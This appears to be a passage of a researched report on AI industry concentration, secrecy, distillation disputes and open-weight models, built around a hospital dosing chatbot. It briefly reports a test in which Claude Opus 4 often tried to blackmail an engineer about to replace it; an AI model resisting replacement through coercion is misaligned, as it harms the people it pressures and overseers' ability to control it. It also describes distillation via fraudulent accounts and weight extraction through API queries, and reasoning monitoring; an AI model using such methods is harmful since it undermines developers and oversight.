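Independent researchers can't afford to repeat a leading model's training to find out where a fault began. Concentration may also affect who does research, and Marciniak cites two studies of this. Ahmed and Wahed analysed 171,394 papers from 57 computer-science conferences and found that large technology firms and elite universities increased their presence as deep learning spread, while that of lower-ranked universities fell. Unequal access to computing was an important reason. Besiroglu and colleagues found that purely academic teams had become less common in fields that need a lot of computing, and warned that this could weaken independent scrutiny. Both studies measure who publishes, which is only an indirect sign of how many faults go unnoticed, because a university without a large cluster can still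 test a chatbot by sending it thousands of dosing questions.

Software that runs models on ordinary computers reduces the need for expensive chips. The most widely adopted example is llama.cpp, which uses compressed weights so that a model with 7 billion weights fits in an ordinary computer's memory. In *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, Lee, Li and Widder (2026) studied 7,681 accepted changes to the project. The share made by individual volunteers fell from about 65 per cent in the project's earliest quarters to about 30 per cent by 2026, as companies and the core team did more of the work. In February 2026 the founding team joined Hugging Face, whose business depends on remaining the main place to download open models. Lee and colleagues conclude that control has moved to chip makers, distributors and the project's core maintainers.

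This kind of control is weaker than a provider's control over an API. The software supports 17 types of hardware, including chips from Intel, AMD, Qualcomm and Huawei, and anyone may copy its code and develop it separately. Hugging Face could make new models awkward to run, but it could not switch off the copy on a hospital's computer. Compression can change a model's answers, so the examiner's results from the small version may not hold for the original.

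#### Bargaining without an alternative

A large customer might ask a provider for advance notice of updates, permission to fine-tune, or a model version that stays fixed for a year. It has more bargaining power if another provider will agree to these terms. Customers seem to be in a good position to bargain. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while the company must keep paying for its chips.

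Being able to switch providers helps a customer only if another provider offers what the customer wants. If every leading developer keeps its training data secret, a hospital that switches still cannot check the data. It may get a better price or a lower error rate, because providers compete on those. A small hospital also has little bargaining power, and if it buys the model through a cloud marketplace, another company stands between it and the developer who could correct the weights.

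#### One owner for several layers

Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells applications. This could make its AI easier to modify, because Google can change any layer itself and can't blame an outside supplier for a fault. It also makes the industry harder to observe, because Google can allocate chips to its own researchers by an internal decision. When Anthropic rents chips from Google, by contrast, the two companies have a contract that a regulator can request and that securities law may require them to disclose.

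A company that owns several layers may also have conflicting interests. Amazon values its holdings in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). If Amazon found a serious fault in Claude while hosting it, publishing the fault could reduce the value of that investment. Amazon might still publish it to protect its cloud customers or its reputation, but a regulator would be unwise to rely on Amazon as an independent inspector.

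### What stock-market filings have made visible

Without seeing the contracts, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer is free to change supplier, or which company could stop a harmful service. US companies that sell shares to the public must disclose a great deal about their finances, and Anthropic's listing has made some of these contracts public for the first time. The first version of its prospectus included 33 exhibits, among them agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes from Anthropic, instead of cash, as rent for chips. The notes normally carry 9 per cent interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt.

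Much of what a competitor would want to know is still secret. Rijo found that Anthropic had blacked out chip prices, the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and the capacity amounts tied to Amazon's. A federal rule lets companies omit information that they keep confidential and consider immaterial to investors. Someone studying whether Google's targets put pressure on Anthropic's release dates can therefore see that the targets exist, but not what they are.

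Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and found 18 business ties, but both sides named each other in only four. Alphabet called its counterparty "a private company", and Akamai disclosed an $11.6 billion contract that the prospectus did not mention. Partners tended to name Anthropic when the deal was large compared with their own revenue. Akamai's contract came to about 39 per cent of its revenue a year, whereas Google's much bigger contract came to only about 4 per cent of Alphabet's. Cape Fear Advisors is a small advisory newsletter and did this comparison itself, but relative deal size makes sense as an explanation, because securities law bases disclosure on what matters to each company's investors, which lets the largest companies say the least about their deals.

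OpenAI remains much harder to observe. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, but had published no prospectus by mid-November. AIStockWire pieced together OpenAI's contracts from other companies' disclosures and found no cancellation terms for most of them. For Anthropic, AIStockWire found that the company may end its minimum-spending deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier commits a serious breach and does not fix it.

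These filings help with observability far more than with inspectability. The exhibits cover financing, leases, pay, share ownership and corporate control. An auditor could use them to decide whom to ask about a model, but not to find out whether the model confuses pounds with kilograms.

### The case for a few large firms

Some people who want strong oversight see advantages in concentration. A regulator with 60 inspectors could assign 20 to each of three developers, but only one to each of 60. Large firms can also afford security teams and outside evaluations, and have more to lose from a scandal. If the models are closed, a regulator can order a correction and the developer can apply it for every customer, as in the dosing example. Advanced chips and very large data centres are hard to hide, so a government can find out who can train a leading model as long as few companies can.

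Competition can also make developers less careful. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) built a mathematical model in which several teams race to develop a powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Giving teams more information about each other's progress can also increase it, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to cut corners. This second result is a difficulty for supporters of disclosure, but it concerns what competitors know about one another's capabilities, and a developer could show a regulator its safety tests without showing its rivals how far ahead it is. The model also assumes that finishing first brings an overwhelming advantage, which is not true of ordinary commercial markets such as the one for hospital chatbots.

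Competition also gives a developer a reason for secrecy, since rivals can copy what it publishes. A monopolist would have less to fear from publishing its methods, but it would have no customers to win by doing so, and a government that depended on its model could hardly threaten to ban the model. A regulator supervising a few firms also needs to pay engineers well enough to keep them, or it will have to rely on the firms to understand their products.

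A few companies lead the industry, so customers and researchers have few alternatives, but those companies still compete hard enough to have reasons to rush and to keep their work secret. Brundage and colleagues found that outside evaluators rarely, if ever, receive training data or model internals. This suggests that having few firms has not led to much deeper inspection, at least without stronger legal powers, which weakens the argument that a concentrated industry is easier to supervise.

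Researchers could test the two positions by recording the access each developer gives outside evaluators to each model, and comparing it before and after changes in the market. If evaluators got less time whenever a rival was about to release a model, that would support the view that competition encourages haste. If developers offered customers fixed versions or more documentation after a new competitor appeared, that would count against concentration. Researchers could also compare how quickly regulators get large and small developers to correct faults. They would have to allow for changes in the models, since a developer may restrict access because a new model is more dangerous. The question is open because hardly any such records exist and the leading developers have all worked in the same concentrated market.

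### Antitrust and public computing

Competition authorities could help by blocking acquisitions, stopping exclusive contracts, making it easier for customers to move between clouds, or forbidding a cloud company to use a customer's confidential information against that customer. So far they have mostly studied the AI partnerships. The Federal Trade Commission's report changed no contracts, but it made public information that only compulsory orders could obtain. In 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic did not qualify for investigation under its merger rules. In March 2025 it reached the same conclusion about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but did not control it.

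The American case against Google's search monopoly has gone further. The Department of Justice at first wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but dropped this demand in March 2025. In September 2025 the court barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals for its Gemini chatbot and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. The order is meant to help competitors, so it may give users more chatbots to choose from but gives auditors no access to Gemini.

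Public computing addresses the shortage of chips more directly. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time, data and models. Much of this comes from companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, so the pilot widens access but leaves researchers dependent on the industry. Governments in Europe have bought their own supercomputers. Researchers trained BLOOM, one of the most open large models, on a French public supercomputer. In September 2025 Swiss public institutions released Apertus, a model with up to 70 billion weights, together with its training code and the means to reconstruct its training data. Outside examiners can therefore trace a fault in Apertus back to its training data, which they cannot do with a closed model.

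Public supercomputers are still small by commercial standards. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in July 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, far fewer than developers use to train a leading model but plenty to run and fine-tune a large open-weight model such as Llama 3.1 405B. Buying Nvidia chips also does little to reduce concentration in the chip market. Researchers using a public supercomputer still need the weights of the model they want to study, and they can get a closed model's weights only from its developer.

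## Commercial reasons for secrecy and for disclosure

A developer has several commercial reasons not to let researchers look inside a closed model. Rivals might copy its methods or its model's abilities. Authors might sue over the training data, and newspapers might report the worst test results. Each worry leads the company to hide a different part of the system, and some justify secrecy much better than others.

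### Rivals, authors and newspapers

A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects because its owner keeps it secret. Publication permanently ends that protection, so a company has a reason to withhold even details whose value it is unsure of. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) lists a developer's main secrets as its weights, methods, training data and hardware designs. Toner leads a research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. Toner points out that a secret about method may be a single sentence, which researchers still remember when they change jobs.

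Developers who fear rivals therefore have a reason to hide the architecture and the training scripts. For someone auditing the dosing chatbot, lacking the scripts is a bigger problem than lacking the architecture.

Developers hide their training data partly because of copyright. A list of the books in the data would help authors decide whether to sue. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) names copyright suits as one reason companies disclose so little about their data, and notes that Anthropic settled one such case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. This secrecy protects a company from people who may have a good legal claim against it, but it also shuts out examiners who have no interest in copyright, such as a regulator who wants to search the data for mislabelled paracetamol doses.

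Fear of lawsuits explains only part of this secrecy. Of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues studied, only IBM named the sources of its licensed data. The owners of licensed data have agreed to its use, so a developer has little reason to fear a suit from them. Competition, or a confidentiality clause in the licence, is a likelier reason for withholding the sources.

Companies have more commercial reason to publish tests of what their models can do than tests of the risks. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, which help to sell them, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting risks could expose a company to lawsuits from people the model harms. It can also bring bad publicity. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4, in a test set at a fictional company, often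 tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it, and the press covered this widely. A month later Anthropic published tests in which other developers' models behaved in much the same way, but by then the coverage had focused on Claude. The first company to publish such a result may look worse than competitors that never ran the test.

### How distillation copies an ability

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. A developer that wanted its own model to calculate doses could proceed like this:

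1. Write 50,000 dosing questions, or have a model write them.
2. Send the questions to the teacher through its API and save the answers.
3. Check the answers with an ordinary calculator and discard the wrong ones.
4. Fine-tune the student on the rest, adjusting its weights so that it gives a higher score to each token the teacher wrote.
5. Test the student, and go back to the teacher for more examples of whatever it still gets wrong.

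Developers routinely distill their own models. Google, for instance, distilled its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Toner explains that distillation can shorten or replace some stages of building a model but cannot copy a whole one.

In the version of distillation that Google researchers described in 2015, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities as well as its final choices. If *p* is the teacher's probability for a token and *q* is the student's, training reduces the sum of −*p* log *q* over all possible tokens, which is lowest when the two models' probabilities match. Someone who sees only the text can reduce −log *q* only for the token that the teacher wrote. The probabilities contain more information per question, for example that the teacher gave 330 milligrams a small chance and 660 almost none.

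Probabilities can also reveal part of the model itself. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) showed that ordinary API queries could recover a small part of the weights of commercial models, though far too little to run a copy. Providers then restricted their APIs, which also removed some detail that honest examiners could use.

Reasoning text is even more useful to someone copying a model. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The answer to the dosing question is just 300, but the reasoning might show that 44 pounds is 20 kilograms and that 20 times 15 is 300. A student model trained only on the number has to discover the method, while one trained on the reasoning has a correct token to imitate at every step, including the unit conversion.

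When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Google replaced Gemini's full reasoning text with summaries in 2025. Summaries can leave out details that examiners need to find errors. If a chatbot calculating a child's dose mistakes pounds for kilograms, the full text will probably show it multiplying the weight in pounds (44) by the dose per kilogram (15), whereas a summary may mention only that it worked out the dose from the child's weight.

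OpenAI also had a safety reason for hiding the model's raw reasoning. It wanted to monitor that text for signs of misbehaviour, so it did not want to train the model to keep it presentable. A company that showed the raw text to every customer would come under pressure to clean it up, which would make the text a worse guide to what the model was doing. This is a good argument for not showing the text to customers, but it doesn't explain why an auditor bound to confidentiality should not read it.

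Hiding a model's reasoning is only a partial defence against copying. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and also had it score answers against a list of criteria. A developer can train its own model on such scores without seeing any of the original model's reasoning.

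### The dispute over Chinese developers

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the three companies reached the model through resellers. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. OpenAI and Google also reported distillation by Chinese companies.

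The US government then took up the accusation. In April a White House memo described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", mostly from China, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In late June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest known attack of this kind, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026). On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) pointed out that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs were used to train K3.

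*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who replied that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a new model in 15 days must be a world record. Several AI experts objected that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs. On 27 July, China's commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and accused Washington of double standards, according to The Straits Times' *China accuses US AI firms of using its data* (2026). By then the US Treasury secretary had threatened sanctions. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory and repeated the charge about Fable, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*.

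Moonshot may have made some use of Fable, although Xian's joke is a good answer to the claim that it built K3 out of Fable. The agencies describe billions of tokens of distilled material, which cannot have replaced pre-training because a leading model needs trillions of words for that stage. The copied text could still have improved K3 in fine-tuning, which needs much less data and time.

The agencies also describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. Toner had told the Senate in April that the evidence of distillation was strong, but that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up. The public evidence seems to support Toner's view better. The number of exchanges shows how hard the companies tried to copy American models, but not how much their own models improved as a result.

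Calling the copying "theft" also oversimplifies the legal position. The American developers say the copiers broke their terms of service, which is a breach of contract. Toner thinks using distillation to recreate a competitor's training data might count as improperly acquiring a trade secret. CyberScoop notes that the American companies are also defending themselves against artists and authors who say the companies trained on their work illegally.

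Outsiders have little chance of settling the argument. Anyone can download K3's weights, but they contain no list of the texts the model learned from. The evidence against Moonshot is in account records held by Anthropic and the government. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because it supports restrictions on chip exports to China and argues that distillation makes them more necessary.

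The measures against copying also affect people who want to test models. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because copiers exploited these routes most often. It is working on ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse for customers. Its detection systems look for huge numbers of repetitive prompts about one narrow ability. A regulator that sent 50,000 versions of a dosing question through several hospitals' accounts would produce much the same pattern. The provider could solve this by registering auditors in advance, but it would then know when they were testing the model.

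### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most detailed measure of what companies withhold is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities began in 2023. (A foundation model is the model at the centre of a generative AI system.) The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point, such as whether the developer discloses the size of its training data. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use.

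Two researchers independently score each company on every indicator. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4 per cent of 1,300 decisions and discussed the rest. The companies could then respond to their scores and clarify or correct their disclosures, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
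| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in the first three editions, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Among the six companies that the researchers assessed every year, Meta fell from first place to last and OpenAI from second to fifth.

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) took that year's rise in average scores as a sign that the Index, together with other pressure, was making companies more open. The 2025 results make this harder to believe, but the averages are a poor guide to change over time because only nine indicators stayed the same in 2025. The researchers wrote 55 new indicators and adapted the other 36 from old ones, often making them stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by describing its model's capabilities in very general terms, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

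All 14 companies in the 2024 edition submitted reports on themselves, which disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 only seven submitted reports, and the researchers had to search public sources for the other six, including Anthropic and Mistral. Some of Mistral's 37-point fall may therefore have happened only because it stopped submitting reports. Meta submitted a report in both years and still lost 29 points, which the stricter questions might partly explain. A company that stops publishing a particular fact gives better evidence of a retreat. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024, but not in 2025.

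Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about in all three editions. In 2025 the average company earned 15 per cent of the points for the basic properties of its data, such as size and languages, and eight of the 13 earned none. The averages were 25 per cent for information about how people use the model, 26 per cent for computing and 29 per cent for the model's impact. No company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it cited, so readers can't tell how much a high score on those tests means.

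A company can score high on the Index without letting outsiders examine its model in depth. All points count equally, so providing a change log, which all 13 companies do, counts as much as giving an outsider direct access to the training data. A company can usually also earn the point for something it withholds if it explains that a contract forbids disclosure.

Commercial stakes seem to affect transparency more than Wan and colleagues allow. They conclude that transparency depends mostly on how much each company cares about it, and point to the range of scores, from IBM, which earned all 34 points for resources, to Mistral and Midjourney, which earned none. But IBM's methods are probably worth less to a rival than those behind a leading model, since IBM estimates that its Granite model cost about $10 million and a leading model costs hundreds of millions. Wan and colleagues also found that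 the developers whose models are thought to use the most computing are the most secretive about it. Still, IBM shows that a company can publish nearly everything on the list and stay in business.

### Where security justifies secrecy

Secrecy also protects against theft and misuse, which is a very good reason to keep the weights of a leading model secret. Toner estimates that these weights take up several terabytes. A thief who copied them would have the model's abilities without paying for the training, and could fine-tune away its safeguards. The developer could not take the copy back. Anthropic says that distilled models are also unlikely to keep the original's protections against helping with, for example, biological weapons.

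Theft is a real danger. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of its methods. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of economic espionage for stealing confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading developers. None of these thefts is known to have included the weights of a leading model.

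The argument for keeping other parts of the system secret is weaker. Publishing details of the architecture and training methods could save a hostile state some time, but it would not help anyone attack a hospital's chatbot. Training data may contain private records that a company should not publish. A developer that finds prompts that make its model explain how to grow a pathogen has good reason to withhold them, but it can still report that the safeguard failed.

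Security is hardly a reason to keep energy use, user numbers or the names of outside testers secret. Eight of the 13 companies in the Index describe how they protect their weights from theft. They include Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. If they can safely describe their defences, security doesn't explain why they won't name the publishers whose text they license.

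Toner argues that most of what the public needs to know barely overlaps with trade secrets. This includes the results of safety tests, the behaviour a model is trained to show, the developer's reasons for thinking its precautions are enough, and how far AI is speeding up the developer's own research. Her claim seems right for the first three in that disclosing them would do little to help rivals copy a model, although a bad test result can still drive customers away. The case for publishing the last is weaker because it would show rivals how far ahead a developer was, which is risky in the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. A developer could give those figures only to the government.

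Toner also suggests on-site audits under a confidentiality agreement. Every extra copy of the weights gives hackers another target, so developers can reasonably refuse to send them to an auditor. This objection is much weaker when the audit is on-site, because the weights stay on the developer's own systems, which are already exposed to spies. Therefore, although security is a good reason not to publish the weights of a dangerous model, it is a poor reason to withhold basic training documentation from outside evaluators.

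### What a company gains by disclosing

Business customers may refuse to buy an undocumented product. A hospital, for example, has to consider its regulator and its liability, so a developer that answers its questions may win the contract. The three highest-scoring companies in the 2025 Index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. But Amazon, which Wan and colleagues also class as mainly a seller to businesses, scored 39, slightly below average. One company that declined to take part said that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for firms with business customers. A large customer can also get documents privately under a confidentiality agreement, which leaves researchers and patients without access to them.

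Large customers often ask suppliers for a certificate from an independent auditor as well. In January 2025 Anthropic announced that it had obtained one under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The auditor checks whether a company has procedures for assessing risks and follows them. A hospital could reasonably find that somewhat reassuring, but it would still have to test the doses itself.

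Insurers could ask for more disclosure, because they lose money if a system fails more often than they expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, offers insurance for AI agents together with a safety standard and audits against it. A software vendor that wants the insurance has a reason to let somebody test its product. But the audit covers the vendor's application, and if the vendor rents a closed model through an API, it cannot open that model to the auditor. An insurer that finds the risk too hard to judge can also exclude AI from its policies, which leaves it no reason to inspect anything.

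Companies publish research partly to recruit scientists, who want credit for their work. Some scientists will not join a company that forbids them to publish. Apple, which had been unusually secretive, announced in December 2016 that its AI researchers could publish, after academics had complained for years that its secrecy made it hard for the company to hire researchers. This motive encourages companies to publish new methods, which bring researchers credit, more than details such as how they filtered their training data, because documenting those rarely earns them much.

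Leading developers publish system cards, which report how they tested a model before release, partly to protect their reputations. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without its usual model card, and published one in April after critics complained. xAI launched Grok 4 that July without a card and published one in August. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored near the middle of the 2025 Index, and Wan and colleagues suspect these companies want to avoid the bottom but gain little by reaching the top. To escape criticism, a developer needs a card about as detailed as its competitors' cards, so it can leave out its training data if they all do the same.

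## Open-weight models and what they let outsiders inspect and change

Some developers give up part of this secrecy by publishing their weights. Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3 online on 27 July 2026, and anyone can now download the 1.56-terabyte package from Hugging Face and run or fine-tune the model without going through the company. Moonshot did not publish its training data. Outsiders can change almost anything about how such a model behaves, but they often cannot find out where that behaviour came from.

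### Open weights, open source and fully open

Source code is the text that programmers write and work from, and an open-source licence lets anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose. A model's weights are produced by training, so a developer who wants to rebuild the model goes back to the data and the training scripts. In that respect, weights are more like a finished program than its source code, although fine-tuning makes them much easier to alter than most finished programs.

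In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI. It requires the weights, the code and "sufficiently detailed information" about the training data (quoted in Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025, *Economies of Open Intelligence*), but not the data itself, which a developer may have no right to republish. An open-weight model therefore does not meet the definition, while a fully open model exceeds it by including the data.

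Kimi K3 is an example of what a typical download leaves out. The table is based on NVIDIA's description of the model and a report by The Decoder on its release.

| Part of the model | What Moonshot published | What an outsider still cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The complete file | Tell which examples produced a given behaviour |
| Architecture | The design, with a technical report | Very little |
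| Pre-training data | Nothing, not even its size | Search it for private records, copied books or test questions |
| Fine-tuning data | Nothing about how Moonshot collected or labelled it | See which answers the developer rewarded |
| Code | Fast computing routines and tools for running AI agents | Repeat the training |

A hospital whose dosing chatbot ran on K3 could therefore correct the unit error but not trace it to the training data.

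### Licences that limit what people may do

People who can download a model's files may still lack permission to use them. The licence of BLOOM, whose developers documented its training data unusually well, forbids using the model to give medical advice. A hospital could examine BLOOM thoroughly but could not lawfully build a dosing chatbot on it. This restriction also means BLOOM is not open source in the usual sense, which allows any use. Meta's terms for Llama 4 grant no rights to companies based in the European Union, so a French software vendor can find the files online but has no licence to fine-tune them.

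Moonshot AI's licence for K3 is aimed at competitors. A company that sells access to models as a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its group has revenue above $20 million in any twelve months. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, notes that the licence for the earlier Kimi K2 required only that very large businesses display the model's name. The newsletter Interconnected calls the new threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

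These conditions do not apply to internal use, according to TechInformed, so a hospital may run K3 for its own nurses without an agreement. But it would need 20 Nvidia H100s, at 80 gigabytes per chip, to hold the model's 1.56 terabytes, and these would have cost about $500,000 at early-2025 prices. A hospital that cannot afford this has to use K3 through a cloud platform, much as it would use a closed model, and most cloud platforms need Moonshot's agreement to offer it.

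### What openness leaves concentrated

*Open (For Business)* (Widder, West and Whittaker, 2023) names three things that the most open AI systems offer: transparency, reusability and extensibility. In the hospital's case, transparency means an auditor can examine the published parts of the model. Reusability means the hospital can run the model for its own purposes, and extensibility means its engineers can train it further or build other software on it. K3 offers a good deal of reusability and extensibility but less transparency.

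The three researchers object to the further claim that openness spreads power, because building a model from scratch or serving a large one to many users takes resources that almost no one but companies has. Their later version in *Nature*, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), examines models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power, and concludes that openness alone does not change the concentration of power in AI. Openness can even help large companies, which set the standards that others build on and benefit from volunteers' unpaid work.

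The argument is strongest for computing power, since publishing K3 created no new chips. It is less convincing for distribution, because several hosts can offer the same open-weight model and compete on price, whereas they would need the developer's permission to offer a closed one. Moonshot chose a licence that narrows this competition, but other developers let anyone host their models. The word "alone" also matters, because the researchers accept that very open systems allow some auditing, and an auditor benefits from having a copy of the weights even if Nvidia's market share stays the same.

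Critics also accuse companies of open-washing, which means calling a model open to gain the reputation of open-source software while publishing little of the model. In *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) assessed more than 45 text and image systems on 14 aspects of openness, including training data, documentation, licence and means of access. They found that many systems described by their makers as open source were open-weight at best, and that many providers withheld information about their training and fine-tuning data. The label may also help companies under the European Union's AI Act, which treats open-source systems more leniently. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse therefore warn against judging openness by one feature, such as the licence. A regulator that relied on one feature would treat K3 and a model with published data alike, or would rank BLOOM below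 a model with a permissive licence and secret data.

### Downloads and disclosure on Hugging Face

Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work for Hugging Face, studied who makes the open models that people use. They used the company's full record of downloads from June 2020 to August 2025, which no outsider had been able to analyse before. They counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads, or 97.6 per cent of the total. To calculate market shares, they counted only downloads in a model's first year, because automatic software keeps fetching old models that nobody really uses.

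Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60 per cent of downloads. By 2025 their share was marginal. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1 per cent of downloads and American ones 15.8 per cent. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team alone accounted for about 14 per cent. Lambert and Brand (2026) studied around 1,500 leading open language models with data up to March 2026, and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then extended their lead.

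To study disclosure, Longpre and colleagues took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks and paid trained annotators to record the details of the resulting 2,875 models. The table gives shares of downloads within this smaller group.

| Share of downloads | Up to 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models made by companies | 69.2% | 37.0% |
| Models made by individual users | 16.5% | 38.7% |
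| Training data described and available | 79.3% | 39.8% |
| Training data not disclosed | 9.8% | 43.1% |

The rise of individuals is less dramatic than it looks, because many of them compress or convert a company's model to run on cheaper machines and publish the result under their own name. Three groups that mostly repackage models like this accounted for more than 22 per cent of recent downloads. They make models easier to run but know no more about the training data than other outsiders do. Longpre and colleagues also cite an estimate that closed models account for 80 per cent of all use and 95 per cent of revenue, so even a large change among open models affects a small part of the industry.

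The fall in data disclosure doesn't show that the same developers became more secretive, because the mix of models people download also changed. In the early years, about three quarters of downloads were of models that classify or index text, such as BERT, which Google trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books. Generative models now make up much of the list, and their developers have more to fear from rivals and authors if they disclose their training data. Still, an auditor who picks a popular open model today is much less likely to be able to search its training data than one who did so in 2022.

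### Do people actually change the models?

The number of a model's derivatives is one measure of how much people use the right to modify it. Derivatives are models made from another model, for example by fine-tuning or compressing it. In its August 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. People added between 180 and 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year, or roughly 40,000 in all. Alibaba put the total number of Qwen derivatives at more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026).

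These totals are only a rough guide to how much people change the models' behaviour. A compressed copy that gives nearly the same answers as the original counts as one derivative, and so does a version that a hospital has retrained on thousands of dosing questions. Hugging Face (2026) reports that about half of all the models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads, so many derivatives are probably experiments that hardly anyone else used. But the count also misses versions that companies fine-tuned and kept private. Even if only one Qwen derivative in ten involved real retraining, people would have made 15,000 retrained versions without needing Alibaba to run the training.

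The supply of open-weight Qwen models still depends on Alibaba, which has kept the weights of its newest flagship model private. People who want to build on Qwen have to start from earlier models.

### Who controls local use

Model weights need software to run them, often llama.cpp on ordinary computers. Lee and colleagues sorted the accepted changes to llama.cpp by which files each change altered, and worked out contributors' employers from email addresses and public profiles. They read these records alongside company announcements and developers' blogs to understand why each company took part.

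Companies that publish models do little of the work needed to make them run. Across the 69 model families with at least five accepted changes, the median developer contributed no changes to the code for its own model, and developers made 6.7 per cent of the changes overall. The project's core team made 34.4 per cent, and people whose employers the study could not identify made 30.2 per cent. A newly published model may therefore be hard to use on an ordinary computer until somebody else writes the code for it. The core team now works for Hugging Face, and getting a usable file usually involves Hugging Face's website, its file conventions and a conversion script.

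Chip makers have a stronger interest in the project. By 2026 Nvidia accounted for about half the changes to the project's support for Vulkan, a shared standard that lets the same software run on different makers' graphics chips. In late 2024 one of its engineers added a feature that works only on Nvidia hardware, and another contributor asked whether a version for all makers' chips could follow. Lee and colleagues see this as an incumbent steering support for a shared standard towards its own products.

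Counting accepted changes to the software measures how much work contributors did, which is an imperfect measure of their control over it. A faster routine for Nvidia chips also doesn't make the software slower on other companies' chips. But examiners with small budgets will tend to study the models that run easily on the computers they have.

### Public money and fully open models

If commercial interest explains why companies keep training data secret, organisations without that interest should publish more. Apertus, the Swiss public model, is one test of this, because outsiders can reconstruct its training data. Its developers, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre, left out websites whose owners had objected to AI companies collecting their text. Outsiders can check whether the developers followed this rule, but they can't do a similar check on Moonshot's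 K3.

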